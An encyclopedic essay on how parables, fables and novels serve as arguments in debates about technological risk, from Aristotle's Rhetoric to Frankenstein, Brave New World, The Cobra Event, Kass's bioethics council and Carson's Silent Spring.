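# Parables and Fiction as Persuasion in Debates about Technological Risk

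## How a story can carry an argument about technology

People often use invented stories to argue about new technologies. Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), in which a student makes a living creature and then abandons it, still comes up in disputes about biotechnology. In the dispute over whether medicine should try to stop aging, a dragon that feeds on people stands for death from old age. Writers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) tell of sparrows who set out to raise an owl before they know how to tame one. People use stories this way because a technology that does not exist yet has no record of accidents or successes that could settle the argument.

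People were arguing by story, and studying how such arguments work, long before any of these subjects arose. Aristotle described the method in the fourth century BC, and philosophers still disagree about some of the details.

### Kinds of story

A parable is a short invented story told to make a point about something else. In *Logic, Parables, and Argument*, the philosophers Govier and Ayers (2012) retell one of the Buddha's parables, in which a man builds a raft to escape across a river. Once across, he would be foolish to carry the raft inland on his back, and the Buddha tells his monks to treat his teachings like the raft.

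A fable is a parable with animals, monsters or other fantastic figures. In one of Aesop's, a fox flatters a crow into singing, and the crow drops its cheese. The eighteenth-century dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing instead held that a fable comes with its moral attached, while a parable leaves the audience to find it. Stevens (2018), in *Trump, Snakes and the Power of Fables*, distinguishes them by the kind of lesson, with fables mostly showing what behaviour leads to what result and parables more often teaching morals. The dragon story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom fits the first definition and is also called a fable in its title. It is listed first in *Parables & Fables*, an index page on the online forum LessWrong.

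In an allegory, the characters and events each stand for something in the real subject under discussion. Lessing's play *Nathan the Wise* contains an allegory about a father whose ring makes its wearer loved by God and other people. He has two perfect copies made and leaves a ring to each of his three sons, who then quarrel over which is genuine. The rings stand for Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Govier and Ayers point out that a symbol need not resemble what it stands for, as a pen can stand for an author, and they admit that they do not know how to assess logically the link between them.

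In a thought experiment, someone tests a claim by imagining a case and asking what would follow or how we would judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the usual steps as imagining a situation, letting it run, seeing what happens, and drawing a conclusion. Its example from ethics is Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist. Music lovers break into your house while you sleep and connect you to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he stays attached to you for nine months. Staying would be generous, but most people would not call it a duty. Thomson concludes that a right to life does not automatically include a right to whatever one needs to stay alive, and that abortion may therefore be permissible even if a fetus has a right to life.

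A dated scenario is a story of the near future, told in chronological order, that its author presents as plausible. A short one might begin in March, when a company lets its AI system rewrite the company's software. By July the engineers are approving changes they cannot understand. In November they try to go back to the old version and find that it no longer runs. The AI scenarios of 2025 and 2026 have the same structure but are much longer.

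The company in a dated scenario is an example of a company, whereas the raft stands for something of another kind. Govier and Ayers call the relation between an example and its kind "instantiation" and find it in the Good Samaritan, who is an example of a person helping a stranger in need. The reader of a dated scenario therefore has less reason to ask whether two things are alike, and more reason to ask how likely the events are and how typical the company is.

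One work can be several kinds of story. Stevens mentions that many readers regard George Orwell's *Animal Farm* as a long fable. In *Thought Experiments*, Stuart (2020) lists it with *The Matrix* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* among works that philosophers have counted as thought experiments. It is also an allegory, since its pigs stand for leaders of the Russian Revolution.

### Aristotle on invented examples

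Aristotle discusses invented stories in book II, chapter 20 of the *Rhetoric*, his treatise on public speaking. He writes that the two main means of proof for every kind of speech are the enthymeme, an argument whose premises the audience may partly supply, and the example.

Aristotle divides the examples a speaker can use into real events and the speaker's own inventions. A speaker using real events might argue that the Greeks must not let the present king of Persia take Egypt, because Darius and Xerxes each seized it before crossing to attack Greece. Invented examples are either comparisons or fables. Aristotle illustrates comparison with Socrates' argument that choosing officials by lot is like choosing athletes by lot, or drawing straws among a ship's crew to decide who should steer.

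Aristotle gives two examples of fables used to persuade. When the people of Himera had made Phalaris their military dictator and were about to grant him a bodyguard, the poet Stesichorus told them about a horse who had a field to himself until a stag came and spoiled the grass. The horse wanted revenge and asked a man for help. The man agreed on condition that the horse accept a bridle and a rider, and the horse became his slave. Stesichorus said the people had already accepted the bridle, and that granting the bodyguard would let Phalaris mount. In the second example, Aesop defends a politician on trial for his life at Samos. He tells of a fox covered in fleas who turns down a hedgehog's offer to remove them, because these fleas are full and new ones would arrive hungry. Aesop's argument was that his client was already rich, while the politicians who replaced him would be poorer and would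 take more from the city.

Aristotle recommends fables for speeches to popular assemblies because real parallels are hard to find, whereas anyone with a trained eye for analogy can invent a fable. He considers real events more valuable for political decisions, though, because the future mostly resembles the past. He also advises speakers to put examples after the argument, where a single good one is enough because it works like a witness, since a speaker who opens with examples needs a great many.

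His ranking fits new technology poorly. When a technology breaks with the past, his reason for preferring real events is weaker, but that doesn't make invented ones any stronger.

It is doubtful that ancient politicians followed the advice. In *The Use of Animal Fable in Ancient Oratory*, Pierzak (2026) found no certain animal fable in the surviving speeches of classical Athens or Republican Rome, which fill thirty volumes in a standard edition. The stories of orators winning over a crowd with a fable come from historians and biographers, and Pierzak suspects that rhetorical theory inspired these stories.

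### The parts of a story argument

Stesichorus's speech has all the parts of an argument made through a story. The story invites the judgement that the horse was a fool to accept the bridle. The mapping pairs things in the story with things in the world: the horse with the citizens, the stag with their enemies, the man with Phalaris, and the rider's seat with the bodyguard. The unstated premise is that the two cases are alike in what matters, here that a protector who gains control over the people he protects will keep it. The conclusion is that Himera should refuse the bodyguard.

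Philosophers call the story the source and the real matter the target. The source is usually the more familiar or concrete of the two, as when a teacher explains an electric circuit as a plumbing system, the example that Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form:

1. The source and the target are known to share certain features.
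2. The source has one more feature besides these.
3. So, plausibly, the target has that one too, or something like it.

In an argument by analogy, the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. The strength of that support depends on both the known similarities and the known differences between the things compared. A difference that matters to the conclusion is called a disanalogy.

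Listeners do most of the work of matching a story to the real case themselves. Stevens traces how they do this, using a song that Donald Trump read aloud at a rally in Pennsylvania in April 2017 as a comment on immigration. In the song, a woman takes in a half-frozen snake that begs for help, and when it recovers it bites her. Listeners look for something in the real case that asks for help and something that gives it. Because Trump had just told them to expect "problems", they also look for something to match the bite. They rely on roles and relations far more than on surface resemblance. They overlook whatever has no role in the story, such as the work immigrants do after they arrive.

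The story that the prophet Nathan tells King David in the biblical book of *2 Samuel*, in the edition of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), has parts that are easy to separate. David had taken Bathsheba, the wife of his soldier Uriah, then arranged Uriah's death in battle and married her. Nathan brings him what sounds like a legal case. A rich man with great flocks has a visitor to feed, but he spares his own animals and takes the only lamb of a poor neighbour, who had raised it with his children and let it drink from his cup. When David, furious, declares that the man deserves death and must repay the lamb fourfold, Nathan tells him, "You are the man!"

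Govier and Ayers rewrite parables as numbered premises and mark the unstated ones with an asterisk. They put the fictional part in "if" form, since nobody can check whether an invented man stole an invented lamb. Nathan's argument, on that plan, runs:

1. If a rich man with great flocks took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest, he would deserve severe punishment.
2. \*He would deserve it because he had plenty and used his power to take what a weaker man treasured.
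3. David had plenty and used his power to take Uriah's wife.
4. \*No difference between the two cases makes David's deed more excusable.
5. Therefore David deserves severe punishment.

David already knew every fact in premise 3 when Nathan arrived. The parable led him to state premise 1 in his own words before he knew that it condemned him.

The parable does not fully match what David did, and commentators have worried about the mismatches since the Middle Ages. *Double Meaning in the Parable of the Poor Man's Ewe* (Berman, 2013) lists them. The traveller has no obvious counterpart. The rich man steals to save his own flock, a motive David did not have. Above all, nobody in the parable kills the poor man. Most scholars think the mismatches are deliberate, because a closer likeness would have put David on his guard. Berman accepts this but finds a second mapping, in which the traveller is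 Bathsheba, pregnant and in need of protection, and the slaughter of the ewe is the killing of Uriah for her sake.

None of these differences excuses David. Premise 4 concerns only differences that would lessen his guilt. The murder and the wrong done to Bathsheba herself, both missing from the story of a stolen animal, make his case worse than the rich man's. A critic who only counts mismatches therefore has not answered the argument.

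*Arguments By Analogy (And What We Can Learn About Them From Aristotle)* (2014) sets out a dispute over how to word the unstated premise. One option is a universal rule. For the violinist, the rule might be that nobody ever has a duty to sustain, at personal inconvenience, another person to whom others have linked them by force. The argument would then be deductively valid, but it would no longer need the violinist, and the rule is harder to believe than the conclusion. Govier therefore holds that we reason directly from case to case, often seeing a likeness that we cannot fully explain. Bruce Waller thinks we still rely on a principle. In his view, the story makes hearers notice what they already believe, and consistency then obliges them to apply it. In practice, a doubter can test a story by looking for a relevant difference between the cases, or by asking what principle would cover both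 and whether anyone accepts it.

Nathan wanted a verdict, but other tellers want a prediction, which is harder to draw from an invented story. In *Ab urbe condita* (translation of 1912), the Roman historian Livy tells how the senate sent Menenius Agrippa to the common people, who had walked out of the city in 494 BC. Agrippa told them that the limbs of a body once refused to feed the belly, which they thought idle, and the whole body wasted away because the belly had been nourishing them all along. His moral was a prediction that if the commoners starved the senate, they would starve too. Govier says that a case can be as fanciful as one likes when it calls for a judgement, but that the real details of the comparison matter when the conclusion is a prediction. Bellies do nourish limbs, but Agrippa assumed that the senate likewise nourished the commoners, which was the point in dispute.

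### Three jobs for a story

Arguing by analogy asks the most of a story, since every premise has to hold. Many stories about technology attempt something smaller.

At the least, a story can show that something is possible. Govier and Ayers discuss an African parable about a woman who poisons her slave's dinner and makes it look especially good to hide the crime. Her son, assuming she has mixed up the plates, eats it and dies. The story is weak proof that nobody should ever harm anyone, but it does show that a plan to hurt one person can kill another. Govier and Ayers find that conclusion almost too banal to need an argument, but it is less banal when somebody has denied the possibility. If an engineer maintains that a machine can be dangerous only when its makers intend harm, one coherent story to the contrary is enough to answer him, though it doesn't show how often such a thing would happen.

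People can also fail to imagine some possibilities. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite because a spear thrown at its supposed edge would either fly on or be stopped by something beyond the edge. He had not thought of a space that is finite but has no edge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a circle is finite and has no edge, and space might be like that in three dimensions.

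The other job of a story is to make people feel a risk they already believe is real. It does this through vividness, by making the message concrete and easy to picture. *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness* (Braddock, Schumann and colleagues, 2022) quotes two wordings from an older experiment: "an increase in the probability of an accident" and "a high risk of bloody, bone-crushing accidents". An official who has long agreed that a laboratory could leak may do nothing until she reads about one leak and the people it infected. Her estimate of the odds may not have changed, but if she had been giving them too little weight, the story has helped her.

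A single story may do all of these at once, so critics have to specify which one they are disputing. Showing that the owl is a poor likeness of an AI system weakens the analogy, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that a helper could turn on its keepers.

### Persuading, and deserving to

Narrative persuasion is psychologists' term for a change in beliefs, attitudes or intentions caused by a story. Transportation is their term for absorption in the story, which researchers measure by questionnaire. A transported reader of a novel about an escaped virus pictures the corridor and the broken seal and forgets she is on a train. Counterarguing is silently raising objections, such as that a real laboratory would have a second door. Theorists connect transportation and counterarguing because an absorbed reader may have little attention left for objecting.

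Experiments or historical records can show whether a story persuades its audience, but whether it deserves to depends on its premises, which would be just as good or bad if nobody had ever heard the story. The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian, whom Pierzak quotes, saw that a story can persuade without deserving to. He wrote that uneducated country people enjoy a fable and so readily agree with it. Govier and Ayers think the danger is general, because arguments extracted from parables are rarely cogent and the charm of the telling distracts hearers from checking them. Stevens thinks a fable on its own can support a modest general truth, but worries about what happens when a speaker applies it to a complicated real case.

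Agrippa's speech did badly on the second question, and even its success on the first is uncertain. Livy reports that it won the commoners over, but also that the settlement gave them their own magistrates, the tribunes, who were inviolable and could protect them against the consuls. The limbs in the fable get no such concession; they learn that they were wrong about the belly, and the body goes on as before.

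## Warning tales about making life, from Frankenstein to the bioethics councils, 1818 to the 2000s

Menenius Agrippa told his own fable and drew its moral himself. People who cite a novel in an argument about biology usually did not write it, and many of their listeners know it only from a film or from the title. The lesson drawn in the debate can therefore differ a good deal from the one in the book.

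### The lessons of Frankenstein

In Shelley's novel Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt, builds a man from parts he collected in dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses. When the creature opens its eyes, Victor runs from the room in disgust. The creature learns to speak and read by spying on a family in a cottage, but they drive it away when it shows itself. It kills Victor's young brother. When it next meets Victor, it tells him, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," and asks him for a mate. Victor starts making one but tears the body apart because he fears the pair might have children. The creature then kills his closest friend and his bride.

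In that telling, Victor's great fault is abandoning what he has made, and the lesson for scientists is to look after their creations. But Shelley also left room for the lesson that they should not make such things at all. In her introduction to the 1831 edition, she called it supremely frightful for anyone to "mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world", which puts the fault in the experiment itself.

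James Whale's 1931 film made it easy to draw a third lesson, that a dangerous creation can escape. Frankenstein's assistant steals a criminal's brain for the creature, and villagers with torches hunt it down. The creature can only grunt, so it cannot explain what drove it to violence, and the audience sees only the danger. Later speakers could use the film's monster to illustrate a laboratory accident without mentioning that Frankenstein had abandoned his creature.

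### Daedalus and Brave New World

The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected new biological inventions to disgust people at first and then become ordinary. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924) he wrote that if every invention in physics and chemistry is a blasphemy, "every biological invention is a perversion". He gave the example of taking a cow's milk and letting it rot into cheese, which ought to seem indecent but bothers hardly anybody.

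Haldane then presents a scenario as an essay written 150 years in the future by a rather stupid Cambridge undergraduate. In 1951, two scientists produce the first baby grown outside a human body. France officially adopts the method, and by 1968 it is producing 60,000 children a year. By the undergraduate's time, women give birth to fewer than a third of English children. Only a small, carefully chosen group become biological parents, so each generation improves on the last. The undergraduate thinks civilisation would have collapsed otherwise.

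Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) also has babies in bottles, but a world government runs the process. *The Use and Misuse of Brave New World in the CRISPR Debate* (So, 2019) describes the tour of the Central London Hatchery, the one scene that bioethicists keep returning to. Technicians there make a lower-caste embryo divide into as many as 96 identical twins and starve fetuses of oxygen to fit them for dull jobs. The hatchery produces five castes, from sewage workers to world controllers, and conditioning makes each caste's members content with their place.

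Haldane and Huxley imagined much the same technique but disagreed about who would control it and what those people would want, and neither could settle those questions by telling a story.

Huxley's *Brave New World* gave critics of reproductive technology a well-known example, but their objections did not depend on it. According to *Use of in vitro fertilization*, commentators were already accusing scientists of playing God in the mid-1930s, when researchers published the first animal experiments on fertilising eggs outside the body. Opponents repeated the charge more fiercely in 1978, after a British woman had the first child conceived that way. In the early 1960s the geneticist Hermann Muller proposed a bank for the sperm of Nobel Prize winners and other eminent men, and his critics often compared the plan with *Brave New World*, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* records. Huxley,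 though, liked the plan. In *Island* (1962), his picture of a good society, a central bank supplies married couples with the sperm of men with high IQs, as So points out.

People kept making the comparison to "Brave New World" anyway. Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, wrote in "Preventing a Brave New World" (2001) that "Aldous Huxley saw it coming". The biologist David Baltimore brought up the novel when he opened an international summit on human genome editing in 2015, and again at the second summit in 2018. Days before the second summit, news had broken that the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui had used CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place, on human embryos that became babies. He Jiankui had expected the comparison and had just published a commentary arguing against it. By 2019, more than 500 academic articles about CRISPR alluded to the novel, according to So.

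According to So, most of these writers have picked the wrong book. Nobody in *Brave New World* edits genes, since Huxley wrote it more than twenty years before Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA. It has no designer babies, because it has no parents to choose their traits. Unexpected side effects, a main worry about real gene editing, never come up. The upper castes are not improved people either. *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* makes the same point about intelligence, arguing that the hatchery damages the lower castes and leaves the upper ones with ordinary human abilities.

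These mismatches weaken predictions based on the novel more than they weaken judgements. Huxley doesn't show how gene editing would lead to a caste society, so anyone who predicts that it will has to explain how. But the novel as it stands can still support the narrower claim that people could be healthy, contented and badly diminished. Huxley's support for eugenics, which So also brings up, included membership of the Eugenic Education Society and a 1934 argument that England needed compulsory sterilisation. That is awkward for writers who treat him as a prophet, but it doesn't make the society in his novel any more attractive.

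### Frankenstein at Cambridge City Hall

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists put DNA from one organism into another. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing for 23 June. In the press release, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, he warned of "a creation that slips beyond control" and destroys its creator, and said a microorganism could do as much harm as a full-scale monster. He also talked of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein" (Cambridge Day). Some people took this for a joke. GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that Vellucci told them at the hearing that the matter was "deadly serious" and that this was his way of describing what happens when genes are put together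 in a new way.

Vellucci could use the monster to talk about containment without technical language, which mattered to him. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, a film of the hearing, he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were not scientists. But his comparison kept very little of Shelley's novel. He cast the microbe as the monster and Harvard as its maker, and left out what the maker owes the creature.

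Many people in Cambridge were alarmed for reasons that had nothing to do with a novel. Members of Harvard's biology faculty had raised concerns. Jonathan King, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), testified that altered infectious organisms might escape, and said the last person he would trust was an expert who promised there was no danger. In *Current Opinion* (1976), the Boston chapter of Science for the People called the possible effects on local people's health disastrous. Vellucci had also been feuding with Harvard for years, and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot.

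The council referred the question to a board of citizens, including a public health nurse, who spent months questioning scientists. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the delay to research at seven months. The board then recommended allowing the research under new federal guidelines with some extra safeguards. Vellucci moved to ban it, but Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that his amendment failed and the board's recommendations became law. Vellucci eventually voted for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

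So Frankenstein did not decide the vote. It may have drawn attention to the hearing, though the scientists' own quarrel gave Mayor Vellucci reason enough to hold it. David Clem, then a councillor, told GBH News that the committee took the issue away from Vellucci's "grandstanding" by slowing things down. A monster story could show the committee's members, at most, that an organism might escape, and they could accept that and still decide that the precautions were good enough. Phillip Sharp, who co-founded the drug company Biogen, says the settled rules later made Cambridge attractive to the company by removing uncertainty.

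### Frankenfood

In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided not to review genetically engineered crops case by case. Sheldon Krimsky criticised the decision in the *New York Times*, and a reader named Paul Lewis wrote in to agree. Barrett (1999) quotes the whole letter in *new term?*, a message to a mailing list of dialect scholars. Borrowing a General Electric advertising slogan, Lewis wrote that scientists had been bringing such "good things to life" ever since "Mary Shelley's baron". If they wanted to sell the public "Frankenfood", he said, perhaps it was time for the villagers to light torches and head to the castle.

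Lewis was joking about the films, not Shelley's book, in which Victor is not a baron and no villagers march on a castle. Shapiro (1999), a law librarian, searched a newspaper database and was satisfied that Lewis had coined "Frankenfood" in that letter. A newspaper soon ran a story about the word, and the wire services picked it up. *Son of Frankenfood* (Barrett, 1999) reports that nearly every paper in the country then seemed to print a version.

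Lewis's letter contains an argument, borrowed from Krimsky, about how a regulator should examine new crops, but the word "Frankenfood" on its own contains none. A shopper who hears it learns that somebody finds the food unnatural and frightening, but not which crop might cause harm, how, or what the FDA should have checked. The word is as easy to apply to a well-tested crop as to an untested one.

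The nickname's spread through the newspapers shows that journalists liked it, but a change in what people bought or how they voted would be stronger evidence of its influence. It did not deter farmers, seven million of whom were growing transgenic crops (crops with genes from other species) in 18 countries by 2003, according to Boston University's *Frankenfood*. European governments resisted much harder, and the European Union approved no new engineered crops between 1998 and 2004. But Europeans had good reason to distrust officials about food even without the nickname. In 1996 the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people who ate beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe.

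### The Cobra Event

The best evidence that fiction influenced a government in these years concerns *The Cobra Event*, a thriller the journalist Richard Preston published in November 1997. In the novel, a mad scientist infects New York City with a cross between smallpox and an insect virus that destroys nerves. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, traces what followed from documents, memoirs and interviews with nine participants. That December, President Bill Clinton asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether terrorists could combine smallpox with another deadly virus. Venter told him they could, and urged him to read the novel.

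The book frightened Clinton, and he asked officials and members of Congress what they thought of it. John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, found the plot "theoretically plausible". On 10 April 1998 Clinton met seven experts while his cabinet watched, and asked whether fears like those in the novel were realistic. The experts told him they were. Afterwards they proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a national stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics.

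Some writers have treated the novel as the cause. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in Time, wrote that Clinton called the April meeting "as a result of having read" the book. *Science-Fiction Policy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) attacked the whole programme as an exaggerated response to a work of science fiction.

Clinton gave *The Cobra Event* a smaller role in his own account. In the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), the two reporters asked him in January 1999 how he had become interested in the subject. He first cited the bombings of the World Trade Center and Oklahoma City, a cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and the size of the old Soviet weapons programmes. He mentioned novels after these, remarking that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong". He had found Preston's book interesting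 especially because its sources seemed "fairly credible".

Wright's history describes many other people pushing in the same direction. In 1996 Congress funded preparations for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. In August 1997 the biologist Joshua Lederberg brought out a special issue of a leading medical journal on biological weapons. That November the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and claimed that the same amount of anthrax would kill half of Washington. In March 1998 the White House official Richard Clarke ran an exercise for cabinet members about an invented hybrid virus, after his superior had advised him to scare them. Steven Simon, one of Clarke's aides, believed the president had made up his mind before the April meeting.

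Several of these people had also helped with the novel. Richard Danzig, a defence official, helped Preston get access to people in government and made literary suggestions. Frank Young, who ran emergency preparedness for the public health service, advised him, and Lederberg reportedly persuaded Preston to replace anthrax with a less plausible engineered virus. Young, Lederberg and Venter then helped choose the experts for the April meeting and were among them. Some of the experts Clinton consulted about the thriller had therefore advised its author, and one had recommended the book.

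He heard less from the doubters, who judged the threat by what terrorists had done. Wright cites a study of 269 alleged uses of biological agents in the twentieth century, which found only five cases where a terrorist group had used one or tried to. One of those five attacks is known to have hurt people. A cult in Oregon put salmonella in salad bars, but nobody died. Paul Pillar, then deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, thought the fixation on biological and chemical attacks diverted money from general counterterrorism work, which could save more lives.

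Hamre told the president what could happen, but the budget dispute was over how likely it was, and a novel can't help anyone judge that. A stockpile might still have been worth buying, since some of it would be useful in a natural epidemic, and Simon recalled Clinton reasoning that an epidemic would come sooner or later. Given everything else going on, *The Cobra Event* probably made Clinton more worried and more insistent about a policy that others were already developing.

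### Hawthorne at the bioethics council

Kass used fiction more openly than anyone else in these cases. On 17 January 2002 he chaired the first meeting of President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, and he had the members discuss Nathaniel Hawthorne's 1843 story "The Birth-Mark" before they turned to cloning. In the story, a scientist named Aylmer becomes obsessed with a small hand-shaped mark on the cheek of his wife, Georgiana. She comes to hate it even more than he does. She drinks a potion he has made, the mark fades, and she dies.

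In *Science and the Pursuit of Perfection* (2002), a transcript from the President's Council on Bioethics, Kass explains the choice of story. The story is about the wish to remove defects and reach perfection, which he saw as a driving force of modern medicine. He hoped the members would respond to it "as fellow human beings" before they spoke as scientists or humanists. He also wanted to show that people thinking about medicine could draw on more than the writings of bioethicists.

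Kass thought a committee that added up risks, costs and benefits could count a shorter illness or a failed operation but would miss goods that people know mainly from living, and that literature could bring these into view. William May, who opened the discussion, gave the example of parents, who have to accept a child as it is as well as help it to do better. He said that those who only try to improve the child start to see it as a faulty product. Kass also trusted the recoil that such stories produce. "The Wisdom of Repugnance", his 1997 essay against cloning, had called repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". Paul McHugh, a psychiatrist on the council, said something similar about Hawthorne's story. He had shuddered at it as a teenager, and now thought he had understood it better then than he did as a psychiatrist.

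Other members doubted that the shudder was about perfection. The philosopher Michael Sandel said anybody would think Aylmer mad for risking a life over a trivial birthmark. He thought a fair test would need a serious defect, such as one leg much shorter than the other, for which an operation would seem less crazy. The political scientist James Q. Wilson attributed part of the horror to Aylmer giving his wife an untested potion. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called Aylmer a narcissist and a magician, and the geneticist Janet Rowley said he was no scientist. The physician Daniel Foster asked the council not to take Aylmer as a model of modern medicine, where he thought the profit motive was a bigger worry than grand ambition.

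Stephen Carter, a law professor, defended the story against some of this criticism. He said Aylmer's obsession and his control over Georgiana would be just as repulsive if the potion had worked and she had danced a jig. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the moral depends on her death, but it makes the story about a domineering husband, and most patients who want a defect removed are not under the control of such a husband.

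Closing the session, Kass argued that the birthmark comes with birth and stands for mortality, so Aylmer could not remove it without killing Georgiana. Since medicine will never stop until it has dealt with death, he said, we should ask whether the same is true of us. This argument has the same weakness as Agrippa's fable of the belly. Georgiana dies because Hawthorne tied the mark to her heart. Her death can't show whether curing disease or slowing decay would destroy something essential in a real person, which is the point in dispute. Kass did leave it as a question, and he later made a fuller case against greatly extending life. His colleague Gilbert Meilaender drew a more practical question from the story when he asked how anyone could tell beforehand which attempts would go wrong.

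Critics outside the council objected to the method. The bioethicists Guyer and Moreno complained in 2004 that people in their field were using science fiction where they needed science. Martha Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), answered the praise of repugnance by pointing out that people have felt the same kind of disgust at homosexuals and members of low castes. Haldane's example of the cow supports a further objection. If disgust at a new practice often wears off and leaves nothing to regret, it cannot by itself show that the practice is wrong. It might still be a reason to look harder for what is wrong, and Kass's more careful readers could accept that weaker claim.

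Hawthorne's story drew attention to the council. Safire (2002), in *The Crimson Birthmark*, told readers of the *New York Times* about the required reading within days. But the Washington Examiner's *Kass Warfare* described the story as a summary, in fiction, of Kass's own critique, and Bush, who had picked Kass, already opposed human cloning. Members' votes did not match their responses to the story either. In its report on cloning that July, the council split ten to seven for a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research. Krauthammer, who had said he felt distant from the story, voted with Kass, while May, who had spoken warmly for it, was in the minority.

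### Surveys of science fiction viewers

All these episodes depended on a few people in specific settings. To study the general public, researchers have mostly surveyed large samples of people about what they watch and think.

Surveys do not suggest that frightening fiction simply makes people hostile to biology. Nisbet and Goidel (2007) found that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone embryos to obtain cells for treatment. In a nationally representative survey reported in *Fictional scenarios, real concerns* (Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues, 2023), people who paid more attention to science fiction saw both more risk and more benefit in editing human genomes. Conservatives and liberals among them also differed less in how concerned they were. Two further American surveys, from 2020 and 2021, found no significant link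 between watching science fiction and support for gene editing, but people who followed the news or watched a lot of television of any kind were more supportive.

Even a strong correlation would not show what caused it. Someone who already finds biotechnology exciting may look for films about it. Or a biology course may give a student both a taste for science fiction and a good opinion of cloning. Researchers can adjust for age, education, religion and politics, but not for factors they didn't measure, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the viewing or the opinion came first. Psychologists therefore prefer to assign stories to people at random.

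"Science fiction" also covers many kinds of stories, so a viewer who has watched only *Star Trek* and one who has watched only clone horror can give the same answer when a survey asks how often they watch it. One analysis of films and television found that horror was 15 times more likely than action to show genetics as risky. If hopeful stories push viewers one way and frightening ones the other, a survey that groups them together could find no effect.

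## Pesticides, nuclear war and nanotechnology: stories whose effects were checked, 1962 to 2004

Researchers learn more by asking people about one story than about science fiction in general, especially if they can ask before and after it appears. They have done this for a few famous works about technology. In other cases, there are records of what an official did after seeing a film.

### Carson's town and Monsanto's year

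In *Silent Spring*, the biologist Rachel Carson (1962) opened her case against the careless use of pesticides with a two-page story called "A Fable for Tomorrow". A prosperous farming town in the middle of America is full of birds until a blight strikes one spring. Cattle and sheep die, hens' eggs don't hatch, and no birds sing. Children fall ill while playing and die within hours. Traces of a white powder that fell some weeks before remain in the gutters, and Carson writes that "the people had done it themselves."

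She then admits that the town does not exist and that she knows of no place that has suffered all these misfortunes, but she says that each of them has happened somewhere. As with the company in a dated scenario, readers have to ask how typical her town is. They could check the separate misfortunes using the more than fifty pages of sources in *Silent Spring*. The combination is harder to defend, because a town with all these troubles must be rarer than a town with any one of them. In the *New Yorker* version that June, Carson wrote that the town might "soon" have thousands of real counterparts, but in the book she wrote only that it might easily have a thousand.

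Krupke, Prasad and Anelli (2007), in *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring*, explain that Carson wrote the fable to draw in ordinary readers, because she feared the science in the next chapter would put them off. The fable appalled many scientists, who thought allegory had no place in scientific writing. The nutritionist William Darby attacked the "dramatic" chapter and Carson's credentials, and another nutritionist, Frederick Stare, said she wrote with passion and beauty but "very little scientific detachment". Neither complaint shows that her facts were wrong. In 1964, a reviewer named Davis checked 23 of the book's most striking examples and figures and found them "essentially correct", though he thought she had been very selective and had sometimes stretched their meaning.

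The chemical companies answered with stories of their own. Thomas Jukes, of the manufacturer American Cyanamid, replied to the magazine version in August 1962, before the book went on sale. His *A Town in Harmony* (Jukes, 1962) borrows Carson's first sentence to describe a town in an earlier century, where mosquitoes spread malaria, weevils rustle in the cracker barrel, and children die of diphtheria and whooping cough. Monsanto published "The Desolate Year" in the October issue of its company magazine, according to The Far Field's *The Reception of Silent Spring*. The story describes the famine and disease that follow when people give up pesticides. TRANSCEND reprints lines in which the insects emerge "genus by genus, species by species". Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies.

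Carson had not asked for the ban that Monsanto imagined. She wrote, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used." Jukes's town is also a poor comparison, since vaccines, not insecticides, prevent diphtheria and whooping cough. But pesticides had protected crops and saved people from malaria, and both stories included these successes, which Carson's fable left out. Davis also criticised her for omitting them.

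Carson's work had a quick effect in Washington. Mart (2010), in *Rhetoric and Response*, records that by mid-August 1962 four members of Congress had read parts of her magazine articles into the official record. Mart also credits Carson with the later US ban on DDT, the best-known of the pesticides she attacked, and with the creation of the Environmental Protection Agency. But the public was ready to listen. In 1957 the government had begun spraying huge areas against fire ants and gypsy moths. The spraying killed fish and birds and led to protests and a lawsuit. Two years later, news that growers had used a cancer-causing weedkiller on cranberries set off a boycott.

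Carson's effect on public opinion is less clear. The Entomological Society of America, the professional body of insect scientists, surveyed the public in 1962 and 1963 and reported "no statistical change" in opinion on the need for insect control or the use of insecticides. This is weak evidence, because Carson had attacked the society's members and because a reader could agree with her entirely and still see a need for insect control. But Mart points out that farmers were using twice as much pesticide by 1994.

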